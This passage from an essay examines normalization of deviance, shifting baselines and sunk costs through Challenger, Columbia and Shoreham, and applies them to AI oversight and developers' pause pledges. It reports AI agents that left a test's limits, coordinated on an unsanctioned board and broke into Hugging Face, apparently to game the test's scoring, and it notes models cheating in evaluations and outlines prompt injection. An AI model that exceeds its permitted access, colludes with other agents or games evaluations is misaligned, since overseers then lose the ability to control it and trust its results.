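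### The evening before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would spring back too slowly to seal the joint as it opened. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared using cold rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In a bench test the previous year, a ring at 100°F had kept contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it hadn't regained contact after ten minutes.

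In a teleconference that night, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall official, said the recommendation appalled him but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. During the break, a senior vice president told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then decided to recommend the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Challenger launched the next morning, with the rings at about 31°F.

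This was a discrete decision. Identifiable people chose between two clearly different courses, and they could easily have chosen the other, since Hardy had promised to accept a no from Thiokol. The launch director later testified that he wouldn't have launched below 53°F if he had known about the dispute.

Earlier rulings had already settled what counted as a reason to stop. In 1981, hot gas on the rings should have been enough to stop flights. By 1986 everyone on the call had lived with it for years, so the engineers had to prove that cold made it worse. Someone pointed out that hot gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. When they asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't. Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature, and that Thiokol was proposing to invent one the night before a launch, after 24 flights without it. Lund said afterwards that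 Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that it wasn't.

The engineers had better evidence than they realised. The two sides compared only the flights with damaged rings, which showed no pattern between 53°F and 75°F. Including the flights without ring damage would have shown that all four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

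A decision that evening to postpone the launch would have saved the seven crew members, but it probably wouldn't have grounded the shuttle fleet. The engineers were asking only to wait for warmer weather, and the previous August, Thiokol and Marshall had told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying with the existing joint. Officials had decided years earlier, in reviews of one flight at a time, that shuttles could fly with joints that burned.

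### Belief or pressure?

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains how capable people did this without anyone deciding to be reckless. The warnings were ambiguous. A clean flight often followed a damaged one, so the latest fix seemed to have worked. Strange events looked like one-offs, and frequent ones came to seem normal for the shuttle. NASA also had schedules to keep and a budget to defend before Congress. It stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate rarely justified a delay. The officials who reviewed each launch relied on the project's own analysis, so they mostly ratified it. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was even when nobody was hiding anything.

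The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, published a decade before Vaughan's book, gives grounds for a serious objection to her account. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". On this reading, a supplier gave its client the answer it wanted, and nobody's sense of what was normal had to change.

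Some of the people who knew the joint best never thought the damage was normal. Ray had objected since 1977. Boisjoly warned his managers in July 1985 that a failure could cost lives, and his colleague Robert Ebeling began a memo that October with the word "HELP!" Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about the problem. That is hard to reconcile with the testimony of NASA's chief engineer, who said he would have insisted on a redesign if he had known the seal had no reliable backup.

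So power and missing information probably mattered more than the phrase "normalization of deviance" suggests. But Vaughan's account still holds, partly because of Boisjoly's own testimony. He said he had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions, meaning conditions within the range of earlier flights. Even the launch's strongest opponent had accepted burned rings in mild weather. Customer pressure explains the reversal that evening well, but not why so many engineers and managers had let the joint fly for four years.

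### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Insulating foam broke off its fuel tank during launch and damaged its wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board. Foam had struck shuttles for years without destroying one. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found a "pattern of acceptance" throughout NASA, which had tolerated the foam strikes without enough engineering reason. Vaughan recalls that a few days after the accident, the shuttle programme manager held up a piece of foam and discounted it as the probable cause, saying "We were comfortable with it."

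After Challenger, NASA let engineers take part in every level of flight review, kept records of all anomalies, and gave astronauts a role in the final approval. The managers behind the flawed decisions moved to other posts or retired early. But the Commission had also asked for a safety office with direct authority over all safety work, and NASA didn't fully create one. Safety staff at each space centre still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to check.

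This is good evidence that the problem went beyond a few bad managers, since the pattern came back after they had gone. It is weaker evidence for Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the board's staff and the board compared Columbia with her findings on Challenger. Both cases come from one agency, and people studied them because shuttles crashed, so they don't show how often an organisation relaxes a standard and turns out to be right.

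### When the term applies

People now use the term for almost any safety rule that has weakened. It is more useful if it requires four things:

- The organisation has a standard that it accepted itself.
- Someone in the organisation observes a breach of that standard.
- The organisation reinterprets the breach as acceptable and carries on.
- This happens repeatedly, so that each acceptance becomes the starting point for the next.

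The O-ring case meets all four criteria. Most of the testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts don't meet them, because they approved the command without reading it and so didn't notice a breach. That is complacency, and it needs a different remedy. A clearer warning might help a tester, but Mulloy already had plenty of warnings.

An organisation can meet all four conditions and still be right to loosen a limit, because engineers sometimes learn that the original was too cautious. To know that, they need an explanation of the breach and a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Thiokol had predicted a maximum of 0.090 inches. When flight 51-B proved that prediction wrong, the managers found a special reason for the exception instead of going back to the original standard.

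### Agents that worked last time

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents in a 2025 essay. Willison (2025) quotes the core of the essay in a blog post, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, and says it addresses a worry he has had for some time about prompt injection. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. Willison wonders whether anyone will care before an attack does serious economic damage.

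Rehberger criticizes companies for treating the output of language models as reliable when the models don't consistently follow instructions, especially if an attacker is involved. More and more systems let that output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing bad happens, and vendors and their customers mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. They then become less careful or drop human oversight because "it worked last time".

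Repetition and the habit of treating each uneventful day as evidence of safety are obvious here, but the standard is harder to identify. Checking important actions before untrusted text can trigger them is sensible, but a company that never adopted this rule hasn't departed from its own standard. It may have been careless from the beginning. "Normalization of deviance" would clearly fit a firm that required staff to approve an agent's payments, discovered that some were going out unapproved, and dropped the requirement because no money had gone missing.

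Breaches are also harder to observe in software. When a burned O-ring was recovered from the sea, engineers could measure the damage to a thousandth of an inch. When an agent reads an email containing malicious instructions and happens to ignore them, the only trace is a line in a log that probably nobody reads. A company that has suffered no attacks may also not have interested an attacker yet. If it relaxes its standards because it has seen no attacks, it does so on much less evidence than NASA had.

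### The Hugging Face break-in

In the July 2026 test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents were not supposed to have access to the internet or to one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, and were less motivated by stealing the answers.

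The break-in clearly breached a standard. But OpenAI noticed only days later, and when it understood what had happened, it didn't call the breach acceptable. It published a technical report in August and paused some of its training. By the four conditions, the break-in itself isn't a case of normalization, just as the loss of Challenger wasn't. Any normalization would be in how OpenAI had responded to smaller breaches before July.

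OpenAI has disclosed other cases of agents acting outside the limits it had set. The wiki and repository incidents that Kapoor and Narayanan mention show that breaches happened more than once, but not that staff saw them at the time, judged them harmless and kept running agents under the same limits, as the third condition requires.

Cheating on tests may be a better candidate. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says that models are starting to cheat more in evaluations. Evaluators know this and keep testing, as they must. If METR is right about the motive, the attack on Hugging Face began as an attempt to cheat on a test and grew until it hit another company. A developer that had dismissed earlier cheating as a harmless quirk would have made the same mistake as Marshall did with shallow burns. But the evaluators don't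 seem to have accepted the cheating, and Chan thinks it could eventually lead to "full-blown AI doom scenarios" if nobody fixes it.

Like NASA's safety staff, outside evaluators are weakened by their dependence on the organisations they check. Developers give them access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on the companies' good side, as Chan puts it. Some told Axios they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks testing before release comes too late, because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests.

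### Safety frameworks and the pledge to pause

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Some of these policies included a promise to stop if the safeguards weren't ready. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, had seven outside researchers and governance experts grade nine AI companies. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The reviewers said this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

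Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The old policy had promised to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new one, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* covered the change that month.

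The reason is competition. If one company stops alone, others carry on, and they may be less careful. The Future of Life Institute says some of the other companies also made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they want it to be possible to slow down or stop, and the head of Google DeepMind has also spoken in favour of a pause. But according to the institute, each of them would act only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would judge.

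Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several members of its panel share its concerns. Its grades, the highest of which was Anthropic's C+, reflect that outlook. But readers who reject the grades can still compare the old pledges with the new ones.

The frameworks meet the first condition, since the companies wrote the standards themselves. They don't clearly meet the second, because the institute found that four companies changed a rule, not that they broke it and called the breach acceptable. To meet the fourth, a company would have to revise its rule each time a new model came close to it, and one rewrite doesn't establish that. So "normalization of deviance" is mostly the wrong name for what happened to the pause pledges. The companies changed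 them through discrete decisions, which critics can challenge, as the institute does when it asks Anthropic to reverse its own.

The stated reasons also differ from NASA's. Marshall's managers believed the burned rings were safe. A company that makes its pause depend on competitors is saying only that stopping alone wouldn't help, and it can say this while believing the danger is as great as ever. This is more honest than pretending the risk has shrunk, and better than keeping a promise on paper that the company would break when the time came.

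Openness is a limited protection, though. NASA's 1983 waiver for the booster joint was also written and signed. Two officials told the Commission that NASA approved it so that the next shuttle could fly, although the man who signed it denied any connection. Safety rules only constrain people who follow them even when they lose something by doing so. A company would have a good reason to relax a safeguard if it learned that a capability was less dangerous than it had feared. But the change in version 3.0 was made because of what the company would lose by stopping, and that loss will probably be greater for the next model.

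The companies have also tightened some standards. The institute reports that the same four developers and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, though these sometimes lack numerical thresholds. Without such thresholds, a breach may go unnoticed. Engineers could see that 0.171 inches was more than 0.090, but staff with only a phrase such as "significant uplift" to go by could argue about each new model without anyone being plainly wrong.

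The institute also recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. It says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. At Marshall, Mulloy could both impose and waive the launch constraint, and the two officials above him who oversaw the shuttle programme never learned of the constraint.

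## Why gradual change is hard to notice

NASA's engineers measured the burned O-rings and argued about them for years. A slow change often gives people much less to argue about, because no single step breaks a rule and few people remember the starting point. The view that control over AI erodes through small choices rests partly on the idea that people won't notice the erosion, and the best research on that idea is about fish and weather.

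### Shifting baselines and creeping normality

In a 1995 paper, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how biologists tended to judge whether fish were becoming scarcer by comparing the current stock with the stock at the start of their own careers. Suppose a sea held 100,000 tonnes of cod in 1950. A biologist who starts work in 1970 finds 60,000 tonnes, retires when 40,000 are left, and reports that a third of the cod have gone. Her successor starts at 40,000, retires at 28,000 and reports a loss of 30%. Both reports are accurate, but neither biologist notices that the stock has fallen by 72% since 1950.

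Each generation judges change against the world it first knew and mostly ignores what earlier generations knew. Pauly called this shifting baselines. He first applied the idea to biologists and later, in The Solutions Journal, extended it to everyone. This "collective amnesia" may help people accept further losses.

In a software company, a generation of employees can last a year or two. At the company that He and colleagues studied, someone who joined in April 2026 would think it normal that no human reviewed about a third of pull requests. If that share rose to 40% next year, the newcomer would probably see a small increase and not know about the larger one before it.

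In his 2003 lecture *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, the geographer Jared Diamond described a related problem, "creeping normalcy", in which random ups and downs can hide a slow trend. If one summer is three degrees warmer than the last and the next is two degrees cooler, nobody will feel an average rise of a fraction of a degree. People's idea of a normal summer also shifts with the trend. Diamond thinks this made it hard for the medieval Greenlanders to notice their climate cooling, and for the Maya of the Yucatán to notice theirs drying.

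Jared Diamond gives two other common reasons why societies miss a problem. Some problems are invisible at first, such as poor soil under lush vegetation. Others are visible only on site, and the people in charge are elsewhere. The largest timber company in Montana was based in Seattle, so its executives might not have known how bad the weeds were. Both reasons apply to AI developers' internal deployment, which outsiders can barely see.

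People often illustrate this with a false story about a frog that jumps out of boiling water but stays in slowly warming water until it dies. In fact, a frog that lands in boiling water dies, and a frog in slowly warming water tries to leave. *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits* (Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho, 2020) reports an experiment that warmed young bullfrogs in a dry metal container with a lid they could easily push aside. All 15 well-hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9°C, about a degree below the point at which similar frogs could no longer turn themselves over. Eight of 15 severely dehydrated frogs stayed and died. Some experimenters in the 1870s did report that frogs stayed in water, which they heated more slowly than the bullfrogs were heated. But modern biologists reject the legend, and frogs aren't good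 evidence about people in any case.

### How quickly people stop remarking on strange weather

Better evidence comes from 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used a list of words to find the tweets about weather, counted them for each county and week, and compared the counts with each county's temperature history.

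People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and time of year, but the effect wore off quickly. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week about 3°C colder than the local 1980s average prompted extra tweets at first, but not after the county had had more than five such years in a row. People seemed to base their sense of normal weather on the weather from two to eight years earlier, especially the most recent part of that period.

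Moore and colleagues tested whether people had adapted, for example by buying better coats, by measuring the mood of tweets that didn't mention weather. Extreme temperatures still made those tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so the cold still bothered people even though they had stopped talking about it.

The researchers then applied the shifting baseline to climate projections for a future with high emissions. By 2100, the country would be much hotter than it was in 1981–2010. But most years would be only slightly warmer than people had come to expect, and about a quarter would feel cooler than normal.

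The tweets cover less than three years, so the five-year figure comes from comparing places with different temperature histories, not from following the same people as they adjusted. People can also notice a cold week without tweeting about it. Moore and colleagues add that they studied only average temperatures, and that people may find floods, storms and wildfires harder to treat as normal. Similarly, people may find it harder to get used to an event like the Hugging Face break-in than to a gradual change in the share of code that nobody reads.

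### The same change as a yes-or-no record

In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues looked for a way to make slow change easier to see. They told 799 people about Townsville, an invented town where people skate on the lake in winter. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a graph of whether the lake froze each year. The researchers built the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends.

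People who saw the lake record rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 6.6 among those who saw the temperature graph. They even perceived a larger temperature change than those who had seen the temperatures did. The gap remained when the researchers added a trend line to the graph, and in a later experiment with records from five real lakes (7.8 against 6.7). The version published in 2025, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, reports a moderate effect size of 0.40 standard deviations.

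In another experiment, 73% of people shown a lake record thought it contained a sudden shift, compared with 56% of people shown temperatures. But the researchers had generated both records with a constant rate of change. People who thought they saw a shift also rated the impact higher.

A statistical model produced the same error. For each possible year, the researchers calculated how probable a lake's record would be if the chance of freezing had one fixed value before that year and another after it. For temperatures, they used one average before and another after, with the same year-to-year variation. In the lake records, a few years usually stood out as likely turning points. In the temperature records, the year-to-year variation was large enough to account for the trend, so many years looked about equally likely. When the researchers assumed much less variation than there really was,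 turning points appeared in the temperatures too.

Some of the effect may come from feelings about skating, or from the lake graphs being easier to read. Each participant also spent about two minutes on the task, so we can't tell from the experiments whether a yes-or-no record would hold people's attention for ten years or lead them to act.

A hospital system could use the idea by publishing whether each hospital could get through a day without its AI, alongside the share of decisions that doctors still make. If a hospital's answer changed to no one year, that would probably alarm people more than a fall in the doctors' share from 38% to 31%, but they would probably also think the whole change happened that year. The same illusion could affect the dispute about how people would lose control of AI. Looking back, people might blame a committee's yes-or-no vote for a loss that had mostly happened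 before it, as reliance on AI gradually grew.

### What surveys show about AI

The nearest thing to a long record of how people see AI's spread comes from Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation. Since 2021, it has asked US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
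|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 points in about eight months and has hardly moved since. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, two weeks before the second survey. For most people that was close to a yes-or-no change, since they had never had a conversation with a capable machine and suddenly they could. AI improved enormously over the next three years, but through better versions of something people already knew. This fits the experiments on lakes, though one jump is weak evidence, and prominent public warnings from AI researchers in 2023 may also have raised concern.

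Concern about AI stayed flat at a high level after 2023, while the share of adults who use ChatGPT more than doubled, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). If this were habituation, meaning that people react less to something because they have got used to it, concern should have fallen. Worry about jobs grew, with the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rising from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, TechSpot (2026) reports. The steady total also hides opposite shifts by party. Between 2023 and 2025, concern fell by nine points among Republicans and grew among Democrats, which suggests that party politics matters as well as familiarity.

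The question's wording limits what the series can measure. The question is about *increased* use, and people presumably judge an increase from whatever they now consider normal. Someone could give the same answer in 2023 and 2026 even if the AI that worried her in 2023 now seems unremarkable. The question also can't separate mild unease from dread. Pew finished its latest survey on 28 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it doesn't cover how people reacted to that.

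### Getting used to AI, or learning about it

If people start to worry less, they may have good reasons. In Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts, testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command if it came late in a session. Some of that decline could be reasonable. Someone who starts with no idea how often commands are dangerous, and then sees 50 harmless ones in a row, can reasonably put the chance that the next is dangerous at about 1 in 52. If a mistake would do little harm, it is sensible to read fewer commands carefully.

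The reasoning fails when a mistake could be ruinous. Suppose an AI system causes a disaster on one day in 1,000. It would have about a 90% chance of getting through its first 100 days without one, so those quiet days are almost no evidence that it is safe from such disasters. People can learn from them that weekly harms are unlikely, but if they relax equally about rare disasters, they have mostly just got used to the system. This matters for the sort of breakdown Christiano describes, because a record from ordinary times doesn't show how systems will behave in a crisis.

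Changing ideas of intelligence can also make gradual change hard to notice. People long treated chess as a test of intelligence. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, many decided that chess required only fast calculation. AI researchers use the term "AI effect" for this tendency to stop counting a skill as intelligence once machines have learned it. It could be a shifting baseline, in which each achievement soon looks like ordinary software. But Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, so people had also learned that playing chess well doesn't require general intelligence.

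A good way to tell the two apart is to ask people for a prediction beforehand. If a sceptic says that no machine without real understanding could do a certain task, and a machine then does it, she should either change her mind or explain what was wrong with the test. If she quietly picks a harder task every time, her standard is shifting the way Thiokol's did. This matters less for control than it might seem, because people can notice that an agent can move money without deciding whether it is intelligent.

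### Alarm in 2026

The warnings from many insiders in 2026 are hard to reconcile with the view that drift goes unseen. More than 1,200 workers at frontier developers asked the US government to help plan a slowdown, and leaders at some of those companies also want a way to slow down. California's legislators had already written the risk into law.

The workers are the strongest part of this evidence. They have lived with each small increase in what AI does, so if gradual exposure completely dulled people's concern, they should have been among the last to object. But they are a small minority of those companies' employees, and people who sign such letters are probably more worried than their colleagues. It is also unclear how far they were objecting to drift, because a slowdown concerns how fast AI improves, and an engineer could ask for one while still approving permission prompts with little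 thought.

There is better evidence that people notice delegation itself. Anthropic measured and published how much of its research Claude leads. He et al. measured the fall in human review at one company, and other researchers have done so for public code. They all relied on logs, which are unaffected when people's sense of what is normal shifts. So the strong claim that drift goes unseen is wrong. A weaker claim still holds, that people rarely see the total change while they are taking the steps, and find out later if someone kept records and counted.

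Noticing a change doesn't always lead people to reverse it. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, which was sudden, embarrassing and easy to date. But in two slower cases, the organisation noticed the drift and changed its rules to match. Anthropic saw users approving nearly every prompt and made automated checks the default, and the software company let some changes through on AI review alone. Both decisions may have been sensible.

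Diamond treats the failure to solve a problem people have already noticed as a separate step, and perhaps the most common one. He blames clashes of interest. The few who profit from a bad situation have a strong reason to defend it because their gains are large and certain, while everyone else loses a little, at some uncertain time, and has less reason to fight it. AI fits this only partly, since a developer that lost control of its own systems would be among the victims. But the developer gets the gains from delegating to AI now, while the risk is spread over everyone.

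Even a law may not be enough to fix a known problem. Until 1971, mining companies in Montana dumped copper and arsenic waste straight into rivers and ponds. The state then required companies to clean up after abandoning a mine, so some took out the valuable ore and declared bankruptcy before the cleanup was due. Taxpayers were left with billions of dollars in costs for pollution that everyone had known about.

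## Sunk costs and commitments that make stopping expensive

Montana's mining companies could escape the cost of stopping by going bankrupt. Most organisations can't, so they may carry on with something they know is going badly because stopping would be expensive. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has already spent and can't get back. An exit cost, such as a penalty for breaking a contract, arises only if they stop. A sensible decision-maker ignores sunk costs and counts exit costs, but people often confuse the two.

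In 1981, while Congress was reviewing the half-built Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Denton argued that ending a project after investing $1.1 billion in it would mishandle taxpayers' money. Arkes and Blumer (1985) quote him in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* to illustrate the sunk cost effect, a greater tendency to continue with something after investing in it. Sunk costs are only one cause of escalation of commitment, the broader habit of persisting with a failing course of action.

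If an AI developer's directors feel they have spent too much to stop, or would owe too much if they did, the contracts and budgets they approved in earlier years may influence their vote more than the evidence in front of them does.

### Experiments on good money after bad

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play an executive who allocates a company's research money. Some chose which of two divisions to support, while others learned that a previous manager had chosen. The students then found out whether the division had done well or badly, and allocated further funds. Students whose own choice had failed gave the division more than students whose own choice had succeeded.

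Other researchers have had trouble replicating the finding that personal responsibility makes people persist. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, tested responsible students who received bad news, the condition that should produce the most escalation, and found none. Some participants cut the failing division's funding. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, which tracks replications of the original study, lists one mixed result and one failure since 2021. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. Responsibility may well have this effect, but not reliably enough to predict what a particular board would do.

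To test the effect of sunk costs, Arkes and Blumer sold season tickets to the first 60 people who came to the Ohio University Theater's ticket window, randomly charging them the full $15, $2 less or $7 less. They used different coloured stubs to track each group's attendance. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups no longer differed reliably.

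This is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Each group had fewer than 20 people after the researchers excluded couples. Price had no significant effect over the whole season, and the difference in the first half was significant only on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass.

Their best-known questionnaire is closer to an AI company's situation. Participants imagined running an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane that radar can't detect. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor started selling a faster and cheaper one. 41 of the 48 participants said they would spend the last 10% of the budget anyway. When the company had spent nothing and an employee suggested using its last $1 million to develop such a plane, only 10 of 60 agreed.

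The two groups differed in more than sunk costs. In the first version, $1 million buys a plane that cost $10 million to develop, and in the second it buys a plane that cost $1 million, which might be a poor one. To address this, Arkes and Blumer reran the second version with a $10 million plane, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But finishing the plane then cost ten times as much as in the first version. Neither comparison keeps both the plane and the remaining cost the same, so some of the gap could come from a reasonable preference for finishing things that are nearly done.

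In a separate experiment with the same story, people who had already invested estimated the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100, while people who had not invested estimated it at 34. So executives who leave sunk costs out of their calculations could still decide badly because past spending has made their forecasts too optimistic.

Arkes and Blumer explain the sunk cost effect with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. In this account, each extra loss hurts less than the one before it. As a rough illustration, if the pain of a loss equaled the square root of its size in billions of dollars, a first loss of $5 billion would hurt 2.24 units, but going from a $90 billion loss to a $95 billion loss would add only 0.26. Under prospect theory, people also especially dislike certain losses. Stopping makes the loss certain,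 while continuing leaves a chance of recovering it.

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 98 measurements of the effect and found clear evidence that it exists. It separated decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about putting more money into a project. The effect on use weakens over time, as it seemed to in the theatre. Familiarity with economics didn't reliably protect people, so a finance committee may be no less prone to the effect than a group of students. Some individual studies found no effect. In Zambia, for example, households that paid more for a water purifier didn't use it more.

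*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled more than 35 years of management research on why people escalate their commitment to failing projects, and compared the competing explanations. According to an online essay, *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, the results reflect several behaviours, some more rational than others, including protecting one's image, acting on conflicts of interest between managers and owners, and continuing for lack of information or other options. If that is right, many failing projects would continue even if every manager understood sunk costs perfectly.

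### The Shoreham nuclear plant

Most of this research is about individuals, so Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, studied a whole organisation, the Long Island Lighting Company. It spent more than 20 years on a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, New York, that never sold any electricity. The New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996) gives the cost at each stage.

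| Date | Cost | What LILCO planned or did |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $65–75 million | Announced a nuclear plant |
| 1967 | $124 million | Chose a 540-megawatt reactor, due in 1973 |
| 1969 | $217 million | Raised its size to 820 megawatts, due in 1975 |
| 1973 | $560 million | Received a construction permit and began building, with completion due in 1977 |
| Final | $5.6 billion | Finished the plant but never put it into service |

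The cost estimate had grown more than sevenfold before construction started. Stopping then would have cost much less than stopping later, but LILCO expected demand for electricity to keep growing, so it had an ordinary business reason to continue.

After that, the costs grew mostly without anyone choosing them. Federal safety rules changed, LILCO redesigned parts of the plant to comply, and each delay meant more borrowing. Interest made up about $2 billion of the final cost. In 1983, Suffolk County withdrew from evacuation planning, and the plant's backup diesel generators failed a test.

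In August 1985 LILCO ran the reactor at up to 5% of its power. The managers thought a full licence was probable and that further delay would only cost more. But even a low-power test makes fuel and equipment radioactive, so LILCO would have to clean up the plant if it later abandoned it. Disposing of the contaminated fuel later cost $115 million and decommissioning cost a reported $181.5 million, and much of this expense resulted from the single decision to run the test.

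Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to create sunk costs on purpose. He hoped to start building new plants before protesters noticed. By the time they challenged the licences, the industry would have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and he thought no one in their right mind would stop it then.

People on Long Island did stop the Shoreham nuclear plant. In September 1985, customers of LILCO, the plant's owner, were angry about its response to a hurricane that cut off their power, and the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 increased their fear of nuclear energy. That July the state legislature created the Long Island Power Authority, which could close the plant and try to buy LILCO. LILCO rejected three offers for its shares in 1988. Governor Mario Cuomo then negotiated a settlement in which LILCO promised never to operate Shoreham as a nuclear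 plant, and a court upheld it in a ruling available on the legal reporting site Leagle. In April 1989, federal regulators granted Shoreham a full operating licence, and state regulators approved the deal to close it.

LILCO's managers had therefore been right that they would probably get the licence. They gave up a working plant because the settlement meant the company could afford to. The state promised to restore the company's finances and let electricity rates rise, so customers would pay $4.2 billion of the construction cost over 40 years. Shareholders bore the other $1.4 billion, which regulators blamed on management's mistakes, and they received no dividends for five years. In 1994 the average household paid $424 towards Shoreham, nearly a third of its electricity bill.

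The case looks like a mix of gradual drift and a few important decisions. Nobody chose to spend $5.6 billion, but a few identifiable choices, such as the 1985 test, made stopping much more expensive. Then a handful of officials ended the project in a negotiation. Ross and Staw also found support for a model in which escalation develops over time, and they used the case to develop a theory of how it ends.

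### When carrying on is rational

It is hard to say how much of LILCO's persistence was due to bias, because a company with large exit costs can behave just like one that continues because of what it has already spent.

Suppose an AI developer has spent $90 billion on a project. It needs to spend $20 billion more to finish, and now expects only $15 billion back. If it can stop for free, it should, because continuing would lose another $5 billion. The $90 billion is gone either way, so the answer would be the same if the developer had spent $9 billion or $900 billion.

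Now suppose the developer would have to pay $10 billion to cancel contracts if it stopped. Continuing would still lose only $5 billion, so the developer does better by continuing. Any exit cost above $5 billion would have the same effect. An outsider who knew only that the company had spent $90 billion and was still spending couldn't tell whether its directors were making a mistake.

In *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues built a model in which organisations keep putting money into a project without making any errors. Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, suggest that the costs people would incur only by stopping may be crucial to why they continue. The supersonic airliner Concorde gave the sunk cost fallacy one of its names, but may be a poor example of the fallacy. According to *Are Sunk Costs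 Fallacies?*, the British government privately regarded Concorde as a commercial disaster, but political and legal problems made it impossible for Britain or France to pull out.

Bias and exit costs can also combine. If the developer's $15 billion forecast is too hopeful and the true figure is $8 billion, continuing loses $12 billion, and the developer should pay the exit costs and stop. Its directors may believe that the contracts leave them no choice when the problem is the forecast.

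Continuing can be rational for the developer and still be bad for everyone else. Suppose it also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost other people $20 trillion. That adds $20 billion in expected harm, bringing the total expected loss from continuing to $25 billion, compared with at most $10 billion from stopping. The $10 billion contract penalty is part of the reason the developer would continue, but the true cost of stopping is probably lower, because the penalty mostly shifts money to suppliers, who can rent their machines to someone else.

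### What AI developers can get out of

By December 2026, the main frontier developers had taken on several kinds of commitments that would make stopping expensive, and some are much easier to get out of than others.

| Commitment | Can a developer withdraw? | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | Usually only by paying, because contracts often charge for unused capacity | The remaining payments, minus what it earns by using or subletting the machines |
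| Data centres it is building | Yes, though less cheaply as work proceeds | Penalties to builders and a loss on resold equipment |
| Borrowed money | Only if lenders agree | Interest and repayments, which continue during a halt |
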